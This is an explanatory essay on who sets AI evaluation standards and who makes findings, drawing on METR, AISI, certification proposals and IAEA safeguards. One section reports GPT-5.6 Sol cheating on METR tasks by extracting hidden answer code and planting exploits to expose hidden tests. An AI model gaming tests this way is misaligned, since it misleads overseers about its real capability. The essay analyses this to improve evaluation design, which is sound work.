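# Who sets AI evaluation standards and who establishes the facts: international and national bodies

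## Standards, findings and the ways to divide them

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to learn what they can do, how they behave and how often they fail. Companies test their own models before release. State bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also test them, as do non-profit groups such as METR, which measures how capable the most advanced models are. People use the results to decide whether a company should release a model, and to argue over who is responsible for the damage when something goes wrong.

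Lawmakers rely on AI evaluation without specifying what it should consist of. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that developers get little guidance beyond that phrase. They find the same gap in the United States, where the standards agency NIST's risk framework recommends documented test sets and metrics but does not prescribe how much testing is enough. They think the restraint is deliberate, because detailed technical rules go out of date quickly. Somebody else therefore has to choose the tests, and the people who run them may be different people, even in a different country.

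### Four jobs in one word

People use the word "evaluation" for four jobs: writing the standard, getting access, establishing the facts and deciding what to do about them. A disagreement in autumn 2026 over Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, involved all four.

An evaluation standard is a rule, set in advance, for what to test, how to run and score the test, and what result, called the threshold, counts as crossing a line. Anthropic wrote a threshold for itself, which Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that helps build better AI), describes as the point where Anthropic's AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

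Access is what an evaluator may use, such as a model's outputs, its internals, versions without refusals, logs and staff. Anthropic invited METR to check where it stood. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's own list of what it received, reproduced in thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items that it thought too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

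A factual finding is a statement that a particular system, version or deployment (a specific version in use in a specific setting) has a capability, failed a requirement or caused a harm. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

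Deciding what follows from a finding means choosing a consequence, such as a delayed release or tighter security. Here the decision stayed with Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes co-founder Sam McCandlish's announcement that the company would publish its own account of where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself.

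Anthropic wrote the standard, controlled the access, made the first finding and kept the decision. METR supplied a second finding, which did not quite agree with Anthropic's. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document the company conceded that the factor might plausibly exceed 2, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The threshold is 2, so the verdict depends on whether 1.97 is treated as "less than two" or "about two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

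Whoever grants access can also limit how much of a finding outsiders can check. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rival developers how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. That is a serious argument, but the redactions mean that nobody outside the two organisations can test the claim of a doubling, as METR acknowledged.

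Access also depends on time, and evaluators usually accept whatever time they are given. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to test its model Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit the four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

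### One set of runs, three numbers

One body can write a standard and another can apply it, but in practice this separation fails when the result depends on something the standard leaves open. METR's work on an OpenAI model in June 2026 shows how much one such detail can affect the result.

METR measures a model's capability as a time horizon. It gives the model software tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a skilled human needs for each, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. When METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted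 hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

METR then had to decide what such a run is worth. It worked out the horizon three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against an invented 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | below |
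| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | above |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | METR gave none | above |

If a regulator had set a threshold of 24 hours, the same model on the same runs would pass or fail depending on how the evaluator scored cheating. Counting it as failure seems right, because a model that steals the answer has not done the task. Counting it as success is not absurd either, because breaking into the grader takes skill, and that may be the skill that worries the regulator. Discarding the run avoids the question but leaves METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

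Writing "count cheating as failure" into the standard would help less than one might expect, because someone would still have to make a factual judgement about whether the model cheated in each run. METR noted that its result depended on the detection of cheating as well as on how cheating was scored, and that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats. The 24-hour line also lies inside both of the intervals METR gave. Under either of the first two treatments, Sol is below the line if the regulator uses the lower bound and above it if the regulator uses the upper bound. A standard that names a number without saying which estimate to compare with it leaves part of the verdict to the tester.

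METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that Sol fell short of the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR said their review changed none of its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

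A change in the statistical analysis alone can change a verdict. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). A correction of that size would move a model from 28 hours to 22.4, below the hypothetical threshold, without any new tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November capability update, describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure.

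### Three successes in ten

Chance adds a separate difficulty, because a model can succeed at a task in one attempt and fail in another. In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

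A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts has an observed success rate of 30%, but the usual exact 95% interval for its true rate p, the chance that it succeeds on any one attempt, runs from about 7% to 65%. For 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would run from about 21% to 40%. If the attempts are independent, the probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is C(n,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end of the interval is the p at which three or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the p at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

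A threshold, also invented for this example, counts the model as dangerous if it finishes the attack at least half the time. Three in ten is below that threshold, but a model with a true rate of exactly one half would score three or fewer in ten about 17% of the time, so the tester has a fair chance of clearing a model that meets the threshold. With 100 attempts, such a model would score 30 or lower only about 4 times in 100,000.

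A looser threshold, "finishes the attack at least once", is more fragile, though it looks safer, because the result depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 7% has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and more than a 99.9% chance in a hundred. Two testers who make different numbers of attempts could therefore both follow the rule and report opposite results about the same model.

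The computing budget works much like the number of attempts. When measuring trends, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it so that results stay comparable over time. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on the simulated network attack and expected a larger budget would have raised the scores further.

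Findings also depend on which version the tester had. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later state of the same model, which finished the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The confidence interval for that result, about 26% to 88%, overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the two results alone would not prove an improvement. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished that attack before. A finding about "Mythos Preview" that did not name the checkpoint would have been out of date within weeks.

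Two countries' testers may disagree about a model because they ran too few attempts or because they differ on whether an exploit counts as a success. Anyone with access to the model can fix the first problem by running more attempts, but the second needs a decision from someone with authority over the rule. It helps to find out early which problem they have.

### Capability, risk and harm

AISI was measuring capability, meaning what a model can do under stated conditions. Its simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

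A statement about risk needs more than evaluation results. El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation as testing whether failures actually occur, how often and under which conditions. They describe risk assessment as the forward-looking work of identifying possible harms, estimating how severe and likely they are and how soon they might come, and deciding what is acceptable. The two can lead to different conclusions. In METR's view, Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold but still posed a low risk of catastrophe.

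Evidence of harm concerns something that has already happened. To show that a model caused a particular break-in, an investigator needs the victim's logs, the developer's records of the deployment, and reasons to think the break-in would not have happened without the model. A benchmark score helps very little, because a model that can take over a test network three times in ten may have had no part in the break-in, and one that failed the test may have carried it out with a larger budget or a human partner.

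Who should do the work depends on what is being assessed. A tester with a copy of the model and enough computing power can measure capability anywhere. Someone judging risk must know the local defences and have some authority to say how much risk is tolerable. Evidence of harm is held by particular companies in particular countries, and its owners are often reluctant to share it.

### Four allocations

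Either job, writing the standard or making the finding, can go to a national or an international body. That gives four arrangements:

| | National body makes the finding | International body makes the finding |
|---|---|---|
| **National bodies write the standard** | Each state tests by its own rules, with or without recognising the results of others | States share evidence and judge it by their own thresholds |
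| **International body writes the standard** | States check companies against a common rule | One body sets the rule and applies it |

Keeping both standard-setting and fact-finding national is closest to what governments do now. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up testing institutes or similar bodies. One argument for this arrangement is that languages, customs and uses differ from place to place. Another is that legislatures can grant evaluators access by law, which matters if Kokotajlo is right that evaluators will not get proper access any other way.

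The drawback is that a developer may face a different test in every market, and that nobody can compare the results. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's finding as if it were its own, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the test. But the accepting state also adopts the other's scoring rules. A country that counts cheating as success would put GPT-5.6 Sol at over 270 hours. If it recognised a finding of 11.3 hours from a country that counts cheating as failure, it would be accepting a result that its own rule contradicts.

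Supporters of having an international body both set standards and establish facts usually argue that it would be more independent and that its results would be easier to compare. A government may be reluctant to find that its own leading company has built something dangerous, and the current US administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat. Having one tester with one rule would also remove the problem of imported scoring. But an international body could enter a company only if the state where the company is based allowed it. Secrecy is a further obstacle. Anthropic redacted evidence from a report by a single American non-profit for fear of helping rivals, and it is unlikely to be more open with inspectors from a dozen governments.

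An international testing body would not be fully independent. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR has disclosed that its free access to company products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. An international body would hire from the same small pool. Even if it loosened testers' ties to government, their ties to industry could remain much the same.

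Under the third arrangement, an international body or a group of states produces evidence and each state judges it alone. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than a hundred experts prepared with the backing of over 30 countries and multilateral organisations, is evidence of this type, and national AI institutes have begun to run joint tests. The arrangement is attractive because how much risk to accept is a political question, and a state can agree with AISI's three-in-ten figure without sharing Britain's view of what to do about it. Governments can also agree to it more easily than to a binding arrangement because it commits them to nothing. But when two governments read the same evidence in opposite ways, nobody has the job of deciding which is right. The evidence is also less neutral than it looks, because choices such as the token cap or the treatment of cheating have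 already affected the figure by the time a government sees it.

The remaining option is a common standard with national checks. Its supporters hope the standard will provide comparability and the state will provide access and legal force. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that similar evaluations across regions save companies money and make it easier for newcomers to enter the market, even if one country makes the tests compulsory and another leaves them voluntary. It also calls for a balance between standardisation and local fit.

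Gaps in the rule are the weak point, because drafters cannot foresee everything a model will do in a test. The first national tester to meet an unforeseen trick has to decide how to score it, and in doing so writes the standard. A tester in another country may write it differently. The drafters can ask states to refer such questions back to them, which is slow, or they can let a higher body re-examine national findings. The second option depends on how far the higher body may reopen the facts. Lawyers call this the standard of review, and governments have fought over it for decades in food safety disputes at the World Trade Organization.

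## International standards with national licensing

Civil aviation combines a common standard with national checks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes minimum standards for licensing air crews, and each country's aviation authority issues the licences. ICAO then audits the authorities and publishes how well each country complies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar system for AI, called jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would certify states and the states would check companies.

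The proposal leaves out AI that a state builds for its own military or intelligence services. Trager and his co-authors put civilian AI first because private companies build most of the leading models and because arms control is slow and often fails. They also think a civilian regime could be used to test methods that governments might later apply to their militaries.

### How certification would work

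A group of aligned states would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO). Together with national regulators and companies, it would write minimum standards for data centres, AI firms and the regulators themselves. To be certified, a state would have to put those standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them.

Trager and colleagues leave the form of that law open, but they sketch one version with three kinds of licence. The first would cover developing and deploying any model trained with more than about 10^24 arithmetic operations. Before training, the company would tell the national regulator what data, methods and hardware it planned to use, and the regulator would need the technical means to check that the training ran on that hardware. The second would cover companies that train large models and would depend on their security and past record. The third would cover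 operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies and would have to report customers who train frontier models, so a company without the other licences would struggle to find anywhere to train.

Uncertified states would face trade penalties. Certified states would ban imports of goods with AI from an uncertified state anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified states.

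The IAIO could also make applying these bans a condition of the certificate. International agreements usually suffer from free riding, because each member would rather leave it to others to punish violators. If a state loses its own certificate when it fails to apply the bans, enforcement becomes the default, and states would have to act together to avoid it. This stronger version needs more political will to launch. It is also fragile, since the departure of one or two key markets could start a chain reaction that returns the agreement to the weaker version or ends it.

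### Who would find the facts about one model

Suppose a company in a certified state builds a model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon. The IAIO has written the standard. Under the proposal, either the company or a third party can evaluate the model, and the national regulator uses the results to decide on the licence. The IAIO would normally review how the regulator works, not the model itself.

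Suppose next that an institute in another country tests the released version and concludes that the regulator was wrong. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO write standards, certify jurisdictions and, optionally, monitor firms for states that want the service. Their list of its functions does not include reopening a finding about one model. The IAIO could, however, treat the mistake as a sign that the regulator cannot enforce the standard. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, explain that a state fails certification if its rules are too lax or it does not enforce them, and that it then loses valuable trade.

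The IAIO would probably use this power rarely, because every AI company in the country would lose foreign markets over one test that a regulator misread. The power would also not help when two competent regulators disagree. They could score cheating differently, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate, and one could license the model while the other refused. Both could still pass an IAIO audit. The IAIO could amend the standard so that the next model was scored under a single rule, but the first licence would stand.

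The IAIO would inspect companies directly if a state asked it to. Small or poor states, which cannot easily build a technical regulator, could leave the technical work to the IAIO and keep the power to punish. This would save money and let more states join. But the states most likely to ask have the fewest frontier developers, so the IAIO's own inspectors would mostly work where there are no frontier models.

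Trager and colleagues would let other states run their own assessments of foreign regulators and companies instead of relying on the IAIO's certificate, though they warn that this could make the certificate less valuable. The International Electrotechnical Commission's schemes for electrical products do the opposite. Testing bodies review one another's work, and a country may not repeat a test that another has already done, which keeps governments from making the process more onerous or political. A system of jurisdictional certification for AI would have to choose between these rules. Allowing states to retest could leave a developer with contradictory findings in different markets, while forbidding it would make one regulator's error apply everywhere.

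### Three audits of states

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO on three organisations, and all of them audit governments and leave the checking of firms to those governments.

ICAO's auditors check whether a country can oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft and air traffic services, and they can record a "significant safety concern" if it cannot. ICAO has no power to ground an airline, but the US Federal Aviation Administration separately assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards and can ban a country's airlines from the United States if its regulator does not. The European Union and China have related policies. ICAO also organises help. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

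When one state doubts another's aviation safety, it usually protects itself rather than trying to change the other state's judgement. After a Metrojet charter flight from Sharm el Sheikh crashed in the Sinai in 2015, Britain stopped flights between the UK and that airport. It did not need ICAO's permission or a finding that Egypt had broken a standard. ICAO's role in such cases is to work out how the state whose safety is in doubt can improve.

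A government cannot stop software as easily as it can stop flights. Trager and colleagues concede that AI is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to evolve before such bans worked. If a state distrusted a foreign model, its citizens might already be using it through a server abroad or have downloaded a copy.

In shipping, a state that doubts another country's compliance can get more evidence. The International Maritime Organization audits the countries that have signed up to its rules. It has no enforcement powers, but ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that falls out of compliance, and port authorities can send inspectors aboard. For AI, the nearest equivalent is testing a model through its public interface, which shows what the released version does but not its internals, its training or the version that doesn't refuse requests.

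The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, comes closest to judging results. It examines a country's laws and grades 11 "immediate outcomes" meant to show whether the system works in practice. It puts weak performers on a public black or grey list. A listing applies to the country and does not establish whether any particular bank broke the rules.

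Trager and colleagues find the records of ICAO and the FATF encouraging. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, and 23 in 2019, when airlines carried many thousand times as many passengers. The share of countries that comply with the FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because better aircraft account for some of the fall in accidents and, as Trager and colleagues note, it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen. The FATF figure does show that governments will change their laws to pass an audit.

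### How far monitoring could go

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) places audits of states in the middle of a range of ways to monitor compliance. At the mild end, states or companies report on themselves, as states do under the Paris climate agreement. A company might register its large training runs. In the middle, an international body checks that a state has adopted the right rules, and sometimes that it enforces them, as the FATF, ICAO and the maritime organisation do. At the far end, inspectors would look for large data centres and go inside them, partly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear plants. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder with each step towards inspection. Trager co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for each other.

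An audit of states needs a standard to audit against, and the national AI institutes are obvious candidates to help write it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groupings in which they could do so. One consists of the 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, an agreement from the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. These are the European Union and ten countries, including Britain, Japan and the United States. Another is built around the United States and China. The widest consists of the members of the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, which include Brazil, Egypt and India.

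| Who writes the standard | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China, perhaps with the signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Broad international membership | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

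The ratings are judgements and not measurements, but the thresholds row is awkward for jurisdictional certification. Thresholds decide whether a model gets a licence, and the brief assigns them to like-minded states because such states have a similar appetite for risk, even though that group has the least legitimacy. If the IAIO adopted that group's threshold, certified states would be using trade bans to enforce a number that most of the world had no part in choosing. The brief suggests that the groupings work in parallel, with the institutes present in each to keep them consistent.

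Institutes have both technical knowledge and the standing of a government body, a combination few other organisations have. But an institute that drafts the threshold, tests the model and then judges other countries' tests would be doing several jobs that this arrangement is supposed to keep separate.

### What national authorities can do today

Jurisdictional certification needs national authorities that can make companies cooperate. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for such authorities in 20 jurisdictions where nobody trains frontier models, including the European Union. They read laws, guidance, strategies and draft proposals, and coded each provision on general-purpose AI under four headings: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. When they confirmed that a jurisdiction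 had no provisions under a heading, they recorded that as data.

Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions under at least three of the four headings, and 11 have provisions under all four. But only five have more than one provision under every heading, and only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

The national half looks weakest on evaluation. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. They build bodies that can observe models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find. Such an institute can test a public model, or an unreleased one if the company agrees, but it cannot demand the logs. If it finds something alarming, it can publish a report or tell a minister. SecureBio was in much the same position when it tested Astra.

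The paper is a working draft that counts what documents provide for, so it cannot show whether regulators with strong mandates use them or whether those with weak mandates get their way informally. It also leaves out the United States and China, whose regulators would matter most under certification. But it shows that an IAIO that started work now would find little to certify in most of these places. As Schwab and colleagues put it, these governments face models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. The licences that Trager and colleagues describe would give these governments some control over local data centres and firms, but their control over foreign developers would come almost entirely from the import ban.

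Schwab and colleagues argue that these governments can close many of the domestic gaps before any international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. This is one reason to treat certification as a slow project, since a state can give its institute the power to demand access without waiting for a treaty, though a company in California might not comply.

### Private fact-finders in the United States

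American legislators have been moving towards having private bodies establish the facts. An independent verification organisation is a private or non-profit evaluator that a public authority licenses or designates to check AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the main laws and bills.

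| Measure | Status | Who must undergo a check | Who approves the checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Nobody | State Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Nobody; a pilot with up to five organisations | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | The law names no authority |
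| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | CAISI |

California has a procedure for approving checkers but does not require companies to use them. Illinois requires audits but does not specify who decides whether an auditor is "competent" and financially independent of the company. In Connecticut, verification is voluntary, but a verified company can get "evidentiary support" from it if sued. The two federal drafts would combine a requirement with a licensing authority, but neither is law.

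Most of these measures focus on catastrophic risk, and their drafters acknowledge that there are no agreed standards for the checks yet. The measures rely on whatever federal, state and international guidance is available. An American verification organisation may therefore have to choose much of the standard it applies, and a proposed Ohio law would also let each organisation choose which risks to assess.

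These schemes would add a layer between an international certifier and the companies. Trager and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in forestry, where private firms check whether wood comes from well-managed forests and a separate body accredits the firms. An IAIO that audited the United States would be auditing an agency that licenses organisations that audit companies. That could work, but a foreign government with doubts about one model would be three steps from the people who tested it.

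### Evidence and verdicts

Kalkar and colleagues also propose rules for when a company disputes a check. They work for AI evaluation organisations, so they have a stake in the market they describe, but their rules are more detailed than anything in the certification proposal.

They start from the view that a verification organisation's findings are "evidence, not verdicts". The organisation reports what a particular version of a system did under stated conditions, and a regulator, court, insurer or buyer then decides what to do about it.

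Before testing, the organisation files a plan with the public body that oversees it. The plan lists the question, the version to be tested, the methods and the access the organisation needs, and the public body judges whether that access is proportionate. If the company objects, it can offer an alternative, such as different data. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitrator makes a final, legally binding decision.

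A company might lose the arbitration and still fail to produce the material, or the material might not exist. The report must then separate what the system passed, what it failed and what the organisation could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" counts as a legitimate result, because otherwise a company could improve its chances by withholding damaging evidence. This deters withholding only if the result counts against the company. If a regulator licensed every system that had not clearly failed, companies could still benefit from withholding evidence.

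A company that disputes the finding itself can fix the problem and ask for a retest, or give reasons why the finding is wrong. If the disagreement is technical, a panel of verification organisations not involved in the original work reviews it. The administrator of a common fund chooses the panel and pays it from a reserve. Kalkar and colleagues borrowed the idea of an independent review from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order an expert review of a financial firm. They want the law to require companies to pay into the fund without letting them choose their evaluators, because before 2008 credit rating agencies competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated, and the ratings did not reflect the risk.

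The panel gives an opinion and cannot overrule anyone. If the dispute continues, it stays visible in the record, and whoever has to act on the finding must decide which side to believe. Unlike disputes over access, disputes over facts have no final judge, because findings are treated as evidence.

In the case of GPT-5.6 Sol, a plan filed in advance would commit the tester to one way of scoring cheating, so nobody could choose the rule after seeing the results. If OpenAI denied that the model had cheated in a particular run, a panel could read the transcript and give a view. If OpenAI objected to counting cheating as failure, the complaint would belong with a separate standards body, not the panel, because Kalkar and colleagues make that body responsible for approved methods. The panel would also have trouble looking independent, since its members would come from the same small pool of evaluators.

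Jurisdictional certification is attractive for trade because a licence from one country would be accepted in the others. But Kalkar and colleagues say that a finding should not carry over automatically to another version, setting or jurisdiction, since a system's risk changes with its use. A finding about what a fixed model can do with a fixed budget should hold fairly well across countries, because the model is the same everywhere. A finding that a tutoring product is safe for schools in Ohio is less likely to hold elsewhere, because pupils and teachers differ. An import rule that treated both findings as part of one licence would give the Ohio finding too much weight.

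### Objections and replies

A certified state might pass the right laws, satisfy the auditors and then license its own companies without properly checking them. Trager and colleagues would have the IAIO examine enforcement as well as statutes, perhaps with an outcomes test like the FATF's. The IAIO could also track who owns advanced chips, to check a government's account of its own industry. These are reasonable responses to a regulator that is weak across the board. They would do much less about a good regulator that is lenient with one national champion, because auditors who sample its files might miss that company's. This second case is probably the one to worry about, since a handful of companies build the frontier models.

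Concern about secrecy is a main reason why Trager and colleagues would keep companies under their own governments, which would act as a "firewall". Secrets could still leak through the standards, because setting a good limit on training operations may require knowing how efficient the best algorithms are. They suggest borrowing from the IAEA's handling of national intelligence, in which a few staff see the material under strict confidentiality rules and the agency keeps its own ability to check it. Alternatively, a state could recommend a standard without explaining why. They admit that this would be less persuasive and that such measures would only ease the problem.

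The firewall also prevents outsiders from checking the home state's finding. If a government shielded its companies, foreign regulators would be unable to see all the evidence, like outside readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Another option in the proposal is a "club" of allied states, which would trust one another with more information and could start sooner, but would have less authority over anyone outside the club.

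Leading states may refuse to join. To bring them in, Trager and colleagues rely on market access and on seats on the IAIO's board, which could reserve places for the most advanced AI states as the IAEA's does for nuclear ones. They also admit that the great powers disagree more about AI than they did about aviation or about nuclear weapons, which they shared an interest in keeping from other states. The threat of losing market access works well against a small exporter. But many of the leading models come from the United States, so countries that barred its AI would lose products their businesses use every day.

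Ho and colleagues suggest other inducements, such as access to advanced AI or computing resources, but a few countries control the supply of both, and those are the countries whose membership is in doubt. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind an American government that treats sovereignty over AI development as a strategic imperative. If he is right, certification could cover every state except those where it matters most. A partial regime would still be useful, for instance in giving smaller states a common test for what they buy, but it would not achieve what Trager and colleagues want.

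The last difficulty is that standards may not keep up with AI development. ISO and IEC standards typically come up for revision every five years, while Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading companies at about two months. Trager and colleagues argue that a private or mixed public-private body could revise its rules faster than a UN agency, and that the standards could oblige national regulators to adopt changes quickly. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of frontier states could deal with urgent risks first, though it would hear fewer views.

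The training threshold can quickly become outdated. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, 100 times higher than the figure Trager and colleagues had offered as an example two years earlier. They had expected such a limit to need adjusting, but the direction of the adjustment depends on the limit's purpose. If it is meant to cover whatever is at the frontier, regulators have to raise it as companies spend more on computing. If it is meant to catch a fixed level of danger, they may have to lower it, because better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. The member states would have to agree on the purpose before they could sensibly argue about the number.

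## Proposals for an international body that checks the facts

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body audits regulators and normally relies on them for the facts about individual models. Under other proposals, an international body would itself examine the models or the data centres that train them. Supporters of these proposals usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks governments' reports on their nuclear material.

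### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspection system that the IAEA uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Every state without nuclear weapons that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept them on all its nuclear material. They are unrelated to the safeguards that a company builds into an AI model.

The state records how much uranium and plutonium each plant holds and reports changes to the IAEA in Vienna. IAEA inspectors verify these records with their own measurements. They weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. The IAEA's Board of Governors, rather than the inspectors, decides whether a state has broken its agreement. The Board consists of 35 member states and can report a violation to the UN Security Council.

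The basic calculation is a stocktake. For any period, the material unaccounted for is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant had lost no plutonium and its instruments were perfect, the amount unaccounted for would be zero, but measurement errors mean it almost never is. Suppose the combined error has a standard deviation of σ. If inspectors want at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least a 95% chance of catching a real loss, they can reliably detect only losses of about 3.3σ or more. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so detecting a loss of that size requires a σ of no more than about 2.4 kg. A plant that handles 1,000 kg a year with an error of 0.5% has a σ of 5 kg, so inspectors could not reliably detect a loss from its accounts until it reached about 16 kg. This is one reason why they also use cameras and seals.

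When a state disputes a finding, the IAEA can contradict the state but cannot force it to admit inspectors. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. IAEA samples indicated that it had done so more than once. The agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected the waste was held. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

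Governments make the Board's decisions by voting. When it found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, 19 members voted in favour, 3 against and 11 abstained, although all of them had the same inspectors' reports.

Until 1991 the inspectors mostly checked what states had declared, and in Iraq they missed a large secret programme. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in place. Iraq was meanwhile enriching uranium, and did some of the undeclared work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers to search, and with help from foreign intelligence they found the programme. The Board declared Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991.

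The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its Board approved in 1997. States can decline to sign it, but those that accept it must report more of their nuclear activities, including some that involve no nuclear material, and must admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces to check for traces of undeclared work.

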